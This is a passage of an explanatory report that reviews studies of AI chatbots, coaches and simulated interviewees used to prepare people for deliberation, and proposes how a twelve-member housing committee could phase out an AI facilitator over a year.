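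People who answered the written questions alone took slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video, and felt they understood the policy less well. They were also about twice as likely as chatbot users to admit that they didn't know something (42% against 22%). That honesty could be useful, but it adds little to a DQI score. One of these participants opened the Medicaid discussion by asking what the policy had been before and how much would change. A committee would find that question helpful, but it earns very few points because it contains no justification or compromise. Counting requests for information, as Córdova and colleagues did in their hiring task, would show whether the written questions helped in a way that the DQI missed.

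### How far the result reaches

The experiment didn't test how people deliberate once the help is withdrawn, because the preparation was the help, and people discussed the proposal they had just prepared for. If the housing committee's members spent seven minutes with the chatbot before every scheduled meeting, they might have better meetings all year but be no better at an unexpected one they hadn't prepared for. To find out, researchers would have to prepare people for several topics and then have them discuss a new one without any preparation.

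The scoring is another reason for caution, because the same model, Gemma, ran the chatbot and scored the messages. If people picked up the chatbot's phrasing, Gemma may have given them higher scores for it. For whole groups, Gemma's scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the second model, Gemini, which is reassuring. But Li and colleagues report the size of the benefit only from Gemma's scores.

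They also point out that everyone in each group had prepared the same way. On a real committee, some members would skip the preparation, and nobody knows whether the prepared ones would raise the standard for the rest.

The experiment had no condition in which a human asked the questions. The chatbot may have worked better than the written questions only because it replied, which a neighbour can also do. Amina and Joan could interview each other for seven minutes each before the meeting, using the same three questions, which would also give them some practice at listening. Nobody has compared the two approaches, but the human version is free to try.

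### Coached practice in responding to distress

Deliberation sometimes requires people to respond to someone who is upset, which is part of what DemocracyNext calls vulnerability. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI coach can teach people to do this. Each of 968 people had three four-minute text conversations with an AI partner that played someone with a different problem each time, such as a lost job or a parent with cancer. Between conversations, some people got written feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos totalling 90 seconds, some got both and some got neither.

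Kumar and colleagues scored each conversation on six behaviours. People gained points for encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging that person's feelings and showing understanding. They lost points for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing the other person's feelings. An improvement counted as reliable only if a person's score rose by more than random variation between conversations would normally produce.

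| Help between conversations | Improved reliably | Got reliably worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Both | 26.3% | 0.4% |

The coach clearly helped, although nearly four in five people who had only the coach failed this strict test. The videos did surprisingly well for their length, and reduced unwanted advice roughly as much as the coach did.

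In one respect, this is better evidence of learning than the self-reflection experiment, because the coach was absent during the later conversations and people had to deal with a problem they hadn't met before. But those conversations took place in the same session of about 20 minutes, and the partner was still an AI. The coach also taught the six behaviours that earned higher scores, and GPT-4o did both the coaching and the scoring.

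To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. People chose the higher-scoring conversation 93% of the time when the scores differed by ten points, but only about half the time when they differed by one. The coach raised scores by an average of 2.9 points. The researchers estimate that an observer would prefer the improved conversation about two-thirds of the time, though the statistical model they fitted to these choices gives a figure closer to 58%.

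People's ratings of their own performance had almost no relation to their scores. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated 9% as having done so effectively. Asking members how it went is therefore not a reliable way for a committee to find out whether such practice works.

These conversations involved no disagreement. The AI partner played someone who wanted only to feel heard, so holding back advice was always right. On the housing committee, Amina might be upset about the stranded tenants and also want the money that Joan wants for the roof. Joan could acknowledge Amina's feelings perfectly and still have to explain why the roof should come first. The practice covers acknowledging feelings, but whether it also makes the disagreement go better is a guess.

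### Practice in writing a proposal others can accept

Agora, a platform that Ravi and colleagues tried with 44 students, trains a skill closer to the committee's work. Users draft a policy and try to win support for it. The platform holds recorded interviews with 90 people about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants first. A language model reads each interview, predicts how much that person would support the draft, and places the person's avatar on a line from 0% to 100%. Users can click on an avatar to hear about a minute of the person's own voice, then revise the draft and watch the avatars move.

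Students in the control group had the same drafting tool and could see how predicted support changed with each revision, but they saw only generic icons and couldn't hear or read anyone's reasons. The experiment therefore measures the value of hearing reasons, and can't show whether Agora is better than using no tool.

The students rated themselves on problem-solving, interest, feedback, reflection and understanding of others. Only understanding of others differed reliably between the groups, averaging 5.6 out of 7 for students who heard reasons and 4.7 for those who didn't. A language model that the researchers had checked against two human coders scored the students' drafts from 0 to 1. For acknowledging other perspectives, drafts by students who heard reasons scored 0.59, compared with 0.31 in the control group. Their drafts were not reliably more specific or better justified.

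Students wrote all the scored drafts with Agora in front of them, so the drafts show how well they perform with its help. Ravi and colleagues present Agora as preparation for face-to-face deliberation and say future work should examine whether it improves that deliberation.

The platform's feedback also rewarded predicted support, whether or not the deliberation was good. Students were competing for a $50 bonus that depended on predicted support, and both groups ended with about 70–75%, although the control group's drafts were worse. One control student described adding words to hide what the statement meant. Vague drafts can win support by avoiding offence, so a committee that practised this way might get better at writing motions that pass without settling anything.

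### When a handbook did better

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared AI preparation with reading a handbook. The 267 participants prepared to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. About half used Trucey, an AI coach that gave advice in stages and then played the boss in a rehearsal. A quarter used ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest read the handbook, which contained the same negotiation theory as Trucey. Everyone had the same amount of time.

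| Measure | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sense of empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Change in fear of negotiating | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Change in willingness to start a negotiation | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 80.5 |

Handbook readers reported a larger increase in empowerment than Trucey's users did, and found their material easier to use. Trucey reduced fear the most, but its advantage over ChatGPT falls just short of significance on the usual two-sided test, and its advantage over the handbook was tiny. These results are all self-reported. Nobody went on to negotiate, so rehearsing with Trucey might still have helped people negotiate with a real boss.

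*AI-Mediated Negotiation* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the researchers behind Trucey, tries to explain why their coach lost to the handbook. People preparing for a negotiation go back and forth between worries, but Trucey took them through the preparation in a fixed order without an overview, so they couldn't tell what they had covered or what was left. Handbook readers could skim, skip and return, which may have made the knowledge feel like their own. The researchers now recommend giving people an overview first, then a conversation about whatever they choose, and then a rehearsal. They base this explanation on 15 interviews, mostly with people early in technology careers, and did not measure mental effort or navigation directly.

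The handbook worked well, but in the self-reflection experiment a static page did worse than the chatbot. This may be because the page contained only questions, while the handbook was full of advice. The experiments also measured different things: one scored what people did in a discussion, and the other asked how they felt beforehand. Written material may be a good way to give people an overview, while a conversation may be better for getting them to examine their own reasoning.

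### Asking and telling

People who get arguments from a preparation tool might not come up with their own. For example, if all twelve members of the housing committee asked the same chatbot for the case for the roof, they might arrive with the same three points.

Questions avoid this, but not every question makes people think. Trucey asked users to describe their situation, and Duddu and colleagues report that users mostly repeated what they already knew. The chatbot in the self-reflection experiment could ask how a policy would work in practice, step by step. One supporter of the Medicaid requirement replied that they really couldn't say, and later told the group that the requirement's logic was sound but that implementing it could cause several problems. A chatbot would probably help Amina more by asking "What happens to the leak while we save for the roof?" than by asking "Why do you want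 the lift fixed?"

That chatbot's instructions also allowed it to introduce a competing argument, and it told one opponent of facial recognition that supporters might value identifying suspects quickly. In the discussion, that participant acknowledged the benefit before objecting to the technology, and averaged 7.4 on the DQI. Another opponent, who had answered the written questions, wrote down much the same argument without help but left it out of the discussion, and averaged 3.8. Perhaps the first participant benefited from having to respond to the argument, not just from knowing it. The two cases can only suggest this explanation, because Li and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

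### When feedback arrives

Agora gave students a new score whenever they asked for one, while the empathy coach gave feedback only after each conversation ended. Immediate feedback lets people test a change, but it can lead them to adjust their wording until the score rises. With delayed feedback, people have to rely on their own judgement for the whole conversation. Schmidt and Bjork's experiments on arm movements favour delay, since less frequent feedback led to better performance later. Neither AI study varied the timing, so a committee that chooses feedback after the meeting is relying on that older research.

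### Real people and simulated ones

A simulated partner can reply to people and lets them make mistakes without hurting anyone, but it may misrepresent the real person. If Tom rehearses the roof argument against a chatbot playing Joan, he may come to the meeting having already decided what Joan thinks. DemocracyNext objects to simulating absent stakeholders because doing so removes the friction of meeting a real person. It cites the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, where testimony from people affected by the law was one of the most consequential moments. A committee of twelve has even less reason to simulate its members, because they all live in the building and can talk to each other in person.

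Recordings such as Agora's preserve real voices. One student said that listening felt like talking to a person and not to an opinion. But the software predicted what speakers would think of the students' revised proposals, which the speakers had never seen, and chose excerpts to support those predictions. Its predictions matched the interviewees' own positions on the two original proposals 82% of the time, but its predictions about the revisions had no such check. When a prediction is wrong, users hear a real person apparently explaining a view that the person doesn't hold.

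### When the tool supplies the words

A reflection tool can do something similar to its own user. The idea behind the self-reflection chatbot comes partly from *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025), which proposed "AI Reflectors" that would prompt people to think about their views and then combine those views into a picture of where a group agrees and disagrees. The experiment tested only the prompting. Revel and Pénigaud leave to future research the question of how such a tool can encourage reflection without coercing people into thinking a certain way.

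Citizens' assemblies in Japan have used a reflection tool called Cartographer. After hearing an expert, members work with the tool individually, and each table then looks at the results on a big screen before it starts talking. This gives quieter people's views an equal place at the start. But the tool may produce a coherent position and present it to people as if they had expressed it themselves. DemocracyNext quotes Aoyama, a software developer who helped develop Cartographer, as calling this danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience).

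Suppose Joan tells a chatbot that the roof should be fixed before the lift because another winter could double the bill. The chatbot replies that Joan seems to value long-term savings over short-term convenience. Joan likes the phrase and uses it at the meeting. Amina now has to argue that being trapped on the fourth floor is more than an inconvenience, although the chatbot never said which should be fixed first.

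In the self-reflection experiment, there was no sign that the chatbot pushed people towards one side. Opinions moved in the same direction and by similar amounts in all three conditions, and most users thought the chatbot was neutral. But a rating of agreement from 1 to 7 can't show whether people changed their view of what the disagreement is about. Opinions within groups converged more during the discussion when people had used the chatbot beforehand than when they had watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that reflection prepared people to find consensus, but the result could look the same if everyone had absorbed the same framing beforehand.

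Two proposed safeguards offer limited protection. Li and colleagues call for developers to publish their prompts. This would expose deliberate bias, but Aoyama points out that the order of the questions and the wording of a summary can also shape people's thinking unintentionally. Revel and Pénigaud rely on users to judge whether the tool has captured their view, but people who are still working out what they think may accept any fluent version of it. On Habermolt, hardly anyone revised what their agent had written.

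A simpler precaution is to leave out the tool's summary and have each member write the last sentence themselves. The committee could also compare the chatbot's messages with a transcript of the meeting, much as Kumar and colleagues did to check whether people had copied their coach. In about a quarter of the conversations that followed coaching, people reused at least three consecutive words from one of the coach's example phrases, but usually harmless ones such as "it sounds like". The committee should look for loaded phrases like "short-term convenience", especially if several members use the same one.

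## Reducing the help over a series of meetings and deciding what stays automated

An AI facilitator can leave a committee's members more able to manage alone if it does less as they learn to do more. Educational researchers call this kind of help a scaffold. Experiments with students show that structured help can teach people to work together. But in one of the few tests of gradually withdrawing help in a discussion, people learned much more only when a partner kept checking their work during the withdrawal. Some tasks can stay automated because members would learn little from doing them.

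### What collaboration scripts teach

A collaboration script is a set of instructions that gives people learning in a group roles and steps to follow. It might have one student state an argument and another criticise it, then have them swap. The thinkLets used in collaboration engineering also give step-by-step instructions, but their purpose is to get a task done rather than to help people learn.

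Vogel, Wecker and colleagues (2016), in *Socio-Cognitive Scaffolding with Computer-Supported Collaboration Scripts*, combined 24 studies, with 2,825 participants in total, that compared learners who had a script with learners who worked together without one. The scripts raised scores for collaboration skills, such as arguing and giving feedback, by 0.95 standard deviations, or by 0.65 when two unusually large results were excluded. They raised subject knowledge by only 0.20. Radkowitsch, Vogel and Fischer (2020), in *Good for learning, bad for motivation?*, updated the analysis with 53 studies and 5,616 learners, and found effects of 0.72 on collaboration skills and 0.24 on knowledge. An effect of 0.72 would move an average student to about the 76th percentile of students without a script.

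That is several times the size of the losses in the best-controlled experiments on taking AI help away. But only eight of the articles that Vogel and colleagues reviewed measured collaboration skills, and the least precise studies found the largest effects, so the true effect may be smaller. Both reviews also compare having a script with not having one, so they can't show whether people learn more from a script that fades.

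### When a script gives too much help

In *Over-scripting CSCL* (2002), Pierre Dillenbourg warned that scripts for computer-supported collaborative learning (CSCL) can be too rigid. As Vogel and colleagues summarise this worry, a very detailed script may reduce people's motivation and control over their own work, and so displace the collaboration that would have developed naturally.

On average, the evidence doesn't support this. Radkowitsch and colleagues found that scripts had a small positive effect on motivation (0.13), which could be due to chance. In the earlier review, the most detailed scripts had the largest effects on collaboration skills, but that comparison rests on very few studies and could also be due to chance. Vogel and colleagues suggest that many of the students needed the detail because they started with poor collaboration skills.

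An average can hide harm to people who already have the skill. Radkowitsch and colleagues explain that a script should prompt people to do something they can't yet do, using parts they already know. If a student can build a sound argument but doesn't know how to answer someone else's, the script should prompt for a counterargument. Prompting for a claim and then for reasons would only hinder that student.

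On the housing committee, this means Luis and a new member need different help. Luis can already summarise a quarrel, so a prompt to do it would annoy him, while the new member may need to hear what a good summary contains. A live AI facilitator that posts the same messages to everyone will give one of them the wrong amount of help.

### Why fading needs a partner

If a script does people's planning for them, they may never practise deciding what to do next, but they may go back to their old habits once it is removed. Wecker and Fischer (2011), in *From guided to self-regulated performance of domain-general skills*, tested whether a partner could solve this problem.

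They put 126 students into pairs on a text discussion board and asked them to write critical replies to analyses of a pupil's difficulties in mathematics. All the students had a script that took them through six steps:

1. Find the claim.
2. Find the argument for it.
3. Identify what type of claim it is.
4. Identify what type of argument it is.
5. Check whether the argument really supports the claim.
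6. Write a counterargument.

For some pairs, the program faded the script. After a student's second reply, it removed its explanations and began replacing prompts with a request to perform the step alone. In the last ten minutes, it showed only an empty text box. In some pairs, one student checked the other's replies by ticking the steps done properly, and the writer then revised the reply. The researchers assigned fading and checking at random, so pairs had both, one or neither.

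Afterwards, the students described the strategy from memory and were scored from 0 to 7. The 17 students who had both a fading script and a partner's checks averaged 4.24. The other students averaged 1.35, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. Students whose script faded without a partner's checks carried out fewer of the steps once the prompts had gone, while those who had the checks showed no detectable drop.

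The timing of practice also seemed to matter. For two of the harder steps, students who remembered the step on the test had performed it more often than those who forgot it after its prompt disappeared, but not while the prompt was still there. This fits the idea that people learn a strategy by choosing to use it, though the finding is only a correlation.

The experiment has important gaps. Students were tested only on describing the strategy, not on using it in a new argument, and they took the test within the same three-hour session, with no test beforehand. Wecker and Fischer also analysed only one student from each pair, leaving out the one who did the checking, so what the checkers learned is unknown.

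Deciding when to fade help is also difficult. Wecker and Fischer removed prompts after a set number of replies, regardless of how well the student was doing. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* reports that studies with no fading found larger effects than studies that faded help on a fixed schedule. Those studies also differed in other ways, but the result is a good reason not to remove help just because a set date has arrived.

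### How far a committee resembles a classroom

The students in Vogel and colleagues' review were 20 years old on average, typically used a script for about four hours, and had nothing to lose if a discussion went badly. But members of the housing committee may have disliked each other for years, and Amina's neighbours will still be stranded if the meeting fails. Members may also have to stay calm while someone shouts, which no step in Wecker and Fischer's script involved.

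Committee members meet every month, so they can practise the same few skills many times, and they have a practical reason to improve. But they vary more in experience than students on one course, so some of them are more likely to get too much help.

The classroom studies therefore support a general approach better than they support any particular timetable. They suggest giving people specific instructions at first, soon having them do the work themselves, and having someone check that they still do it. We can only infer that this would improve deliberation in a committee.

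### Rules for a meeting

Members should write a summary before the AI does. When a discussion slows down, each of them could take two minutes to write one sentence on what the group agrees about and one on what divides it. One member then reads theirs aloud before the AI's summary appears. This way, members keep practising summarizing and are more likely to notice what the AI's summary omits, such as the cost of another leak when three of them have written about it.

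Group members should also take turns as facilitator, with the AI sending its prompts privately to the current facilitator. Private prompts can be tailored to the person receiving them, and the rest of the group doesn't get used to waiting for the AI to speak. DemocracyNext recommends such prompts for novices, partly because there are too few skilled facilitators. It argues that the best facilitation gradually withdraws as a group becomes able to run its own discussions, and it wants professionals to spend more time training others.

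A human facilitator can also ignore a bad prompt. DemocracyNext criticises software that gives everyone the same speaking time, because one person may need longer to tell a painful story while another can make a point in one sentence. If Amina starts to cry while describing the stranded tenants, the facilitator can disregard a reminder that Tom hasn't spoken.

Another member should act as observer, as the partner did in Wecker and Fischer's experiment. The observer has the card of four questions, which cover silent members, unanswered objections, points of agreement and the decision at hand. Halfway through the meeting, the observer tells the facilitator which of these the group has neglected, while there is still time to address them.

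When the AI does write a summary, members should go through it line by line. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a procedure in which anyone can challenge a clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times per round, and people from underrepresented groups get extra challenges. The program then offers two or three other wordings. If enough participants object to a text, for instance 20%, the group must reconsider it. In the paper's invented example, a summary about transport mentions "inclusive design" but omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were the main concern of 12 of the 200 participants. One of the 12 challenges the clause and chooses a better wording.

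Nobody has tested this procedure, and a committee should change it in two ways. Members should write the replacement wording themselves, because choosing between the AI's alternatives gives them little practice at writing it. They should also read every line aloud and ask whether anyone objects. An optional right to object may go unused, as the right to make corrections mostly did on Habermolt. In a committee of twelve, 20% rounds up to three members.

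Once the AI's help has been reduced, it should return only in situations the committee agreed on in advance. Otherwise, members may turn to the AI at every awkward silence. The help should return in its smallest form, such as one private question to the facilitator, and stop when that agenda item is finished.

### What can stay automated

DemocracyNext sorts tasks into three classes by how much people lose when the tasks are automated. They lose almost nothing with translation, transcription and scheduling. They lose more when AI writes a first summary or shortens a list of questions for an expert, but this is sometimes worth it. Automating facilitation, or the work of making sense of a discussion, is self-defeating because it removes the activity that people came to do.

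Tasks such as transcription can stay automated permanently, because automating them has little effect on members' ability to deliberate without AI. A transcript records everything people said, but whoever writes the minutes has to judge what mattered, so the committee should treat automatic minutes like automatic summaries.

DemocracyNext leaves open whether people should accept a better recommendation that they understand but could not have produced. For first summaries, the answer depends on the occasion. A committee should use all the help available if the boiler might fail tonight, but it can accept a worse summary for the sake of practice when it is discussing next year's garden budget.

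The self-defeating class is the most controversial because it includes the tasks people most want to automate to reach more of the public.

### The case for scale

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between three democratic aims: equality (every voice counts the same), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through). As Tessler and colleagues explain, a mass vote provides equality and inclusion but no deliberation. Online forums can combine inclusion with deliberation, but organised interests may dominate them. A Deliberative Poll offers equality and deliberation but is hard to run for very large numbers of people.

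Tessler and colleagues argue that AI mediation could ease this conflict. The Habermas Machine wrote statements in seconds, whereas human mediators needed several minutes, and a program like it could in principle handle opinions from a very large group. Enríquez and colleagues make a similar argument about cost. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and adding more means paying for more trained facilitators, whereas AI can prompt, summarise and moderate at little cost. They add that ordinary public meetings already leave out many shift workers, working parents and people who don't speak the language well.

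AI can reduce much of this exclusion without taking over facilitation or sense-making. Translation helps people who don't speak the language, and a parent who misses a meeting can read a summary and send in a reply. DemocracyNext accepts both kinds of use, at least in some circumstances.

Facilitation is harder to classify, because how much practice people lose depends on who would otherwise facilitate. Members of a professionally led group don't practise facilitating anyway, so they lose little if AI replaces the professional. If a thousand groups of strangers would otherwise have no facilitator, AI may help them, and the members still have to listen and reply to each other. "Self-defeating" is therefore too strong a word for automated facilitation. DemocracyNext can fairly reply that society needs more people who can facilitate, and that nobody learns to do it at an automated event. That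 is a reason to train more people, but it doesn't justify leaving today's groups without help.

Those groups may not benefit, though. In the experiments on host cities and charities, groups with an AI facilitator did not reliably choose better or agree more than groups without one. An organiser who says that AI facilitation is better than nothing should compare it with discussions that have no facilitator.

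DemocracyNext's objection to automating sense-making is stronger. People turn their separate views into a shared judgement by working out together what they have learned from a discussion and where they agree. A group of twelve can always do this without AI. With ten thousand people, nobody can read everything, so AI has to do some of the work, but each small group can still write its own conclusions before a program combines them. Enríquez and colleagues warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views, so people also need a way to check the result.

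Fishkin's trilemma is about how well a democratic process works while it is running. A city could achieve equality, inclusion and deliberation at one event without making its residents any better at deliberating afterwards. How much this matters depends largely on whether the group will meet again. DemocracyNext expects fifty people who meet over many weekends to exercise more of their skills than a thousand people at one short online event, though this is only a prediction.

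A one-off event has no later meeting at which to reduce the help, so its organisers should concentrate on including people and reaching a sound decision. An assembly that lasts several weekends can reduce some of the help from one weekend to the next. A standing committee has the most reason to reduce it, because its members will use their skills for years and the tool's price may rise or its supplier may withdraw it. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each.

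| Task | Standing committee | Assembly over several weekends | One-off event for thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, transcription, scheduling | AI | AI | AI |
| First summary | Members, then AI for comparison | AI, with members revising it | AI, with a way to challenge it |
| Facilitation | Members in turn, with private prompts that fade | People, who hand over some of the work to members | AI, if nobody else is available |
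| Making sense of the discussion | Members | Members | Members within each group; AI across groups |

### People who would rather not join

AI can widen participation only if people are willing to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent adults in Germany. Each person read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising content or checking facts. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by people. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good the deliberation would be.

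Interest averaged 3.95 overall and was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task. Quality ratings were 0.29 points lower. These differences are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People were especially hesitant about AI summarising content, organising arguments and combining opinions, the uses researchers tend to find most promising. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same.

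The reluctance largely disappeared among people who saw many benefits or few risks in AI, or who thought AI could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. An assembly that advertises its use of AI might therefore fill all its places and still have too few members who distrust AI, which would be a particular problem if it were discussing technology.

The survey measured reactions to a description, and people may feel differently once they have used such a tool. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were mostly positive about the one they used. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that most people deciding whether to join won't have had that experience, so first impressions still matter. Their experiment compared AI only with a person doing the same task, so it doesn't show how many people would prefer an unfacilitated discussion to one run by AI.

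The housing committee has already recruited its members, so its risk is that someone who dislikes the tool will say less or stop coming. Before introducing the tool, the committee should ask each member privately whether it would make them do either. If even two of the twelve say yes, it would be sensible to rely on the card and the observer, and use AI only for translation and transcription.

### A schedule for twelve meetings

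The schedule below follows the single-committee check, with three meetings before the tool is introduced and every third meeting without it after that. "Off" means the AI only transcribes and translates.

| Meeting | What the AI does | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Off | Use the card and set the starting scores |
| 4–5 | Privately suggests specific questions, such as "Ask Joan what another winter would cost"; shows a summary after members have written theirs | Compare the summaries and challenge the AI's line by line |
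| 6 | Off | Discuss a new contested topic, as a check |
| 7–8 | Privately reminds the facilitator of a question on the card; writes no summaries | Summarise aloud and correct each other |
| 9 | Off | Discuss another new topic, as a check |
| 10–11 | Stays silent unless an agreed trigger occurs | Run the whole discussion |
| 12 | Off | Discuss another new topic, then decide whether to keep the tool |

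Two members facilitate each meeting, one for each half. Over the year, each of the twelve facilitates once with the tool available and once without it. The committee draws lots for the order so that Luis and the other confident speakers don't volunteer for the difficult meetings. An observer attends every meeting, including the first three, because adding one later would make it harder to tell what the AI had changed.

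In each half of the meeting, the observer records which of the four questions on the card members dealt with without a reminder from the AI, giving the meeting a score out of eight. If everyone has already spoken, that question counts as dealt with. Two outsiders also score the transcripts of the six "off" meetings using the DQI.

Help should not be reduced before these dates, but it can be reduced later. The thresholds in the next table are examples, and a committee should agree on its own thresholds before it starts.

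| Decision | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|
| Reduce the help | At the latest check, members dealt with at least six of the eight questions, and the DQI score was not below all three starting scores |
| Repeat the current stage | The committee did not meet both conditions for reducing the help, and nothing below applies |
| Bring back one prompt during a meeting | An objection has come up twice without an answer, someone has waited ten minutes to speak, or the facilitator has tried a question and is still stuck |
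| Restore the previous stage | Members dealt with at least two fewer questions than at the last check, but no fewer than their starting average |
| Drop the tool because it may be doing harm | At two checks in a row, members dealt with at least two fewer questions than their starting average, or the DQI score was below all three starting scores |
| Drop the tool because members don't need it | They passed the latest check, and no trigger occurred in meetings 10 and 11 |

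The starting scores matter because a bad meeting without the tool can call for opposite responses. Suppose members deal with only three of the eight questions in meeting 9. If they managed three at the start and five in meeting 6, they were learning, and the committee probably reduced the help too quickly and should restore it. If they managed six at the start, they may be losing a skill they had, and more help could make this worse. If meeting 12 is just as bad, they should drop the tool.

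One low score is weak evidence, because even if nothing had changed, a later meeting would have a one in four chance of scoring below all three starting meetings. The chance that two later meetings would both do so is one in ten, so under the table's rule the committee drops the tool for doing harm only after two bad checks. A false alarm is still quite possible at that point, but a committee loses little by going a few months without an AI facilitator.

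Good scores are also hard to interpret. Members will be taking turns as facilitator and getting an observer's feedback, perhaps for the first time, and either practice could improve their meetings enough to hide some harm caused by the AI. A committee that passes all three checks can be fairly confident that it can manage without the tool, but it won't know whether the tool helped it develop that ability.
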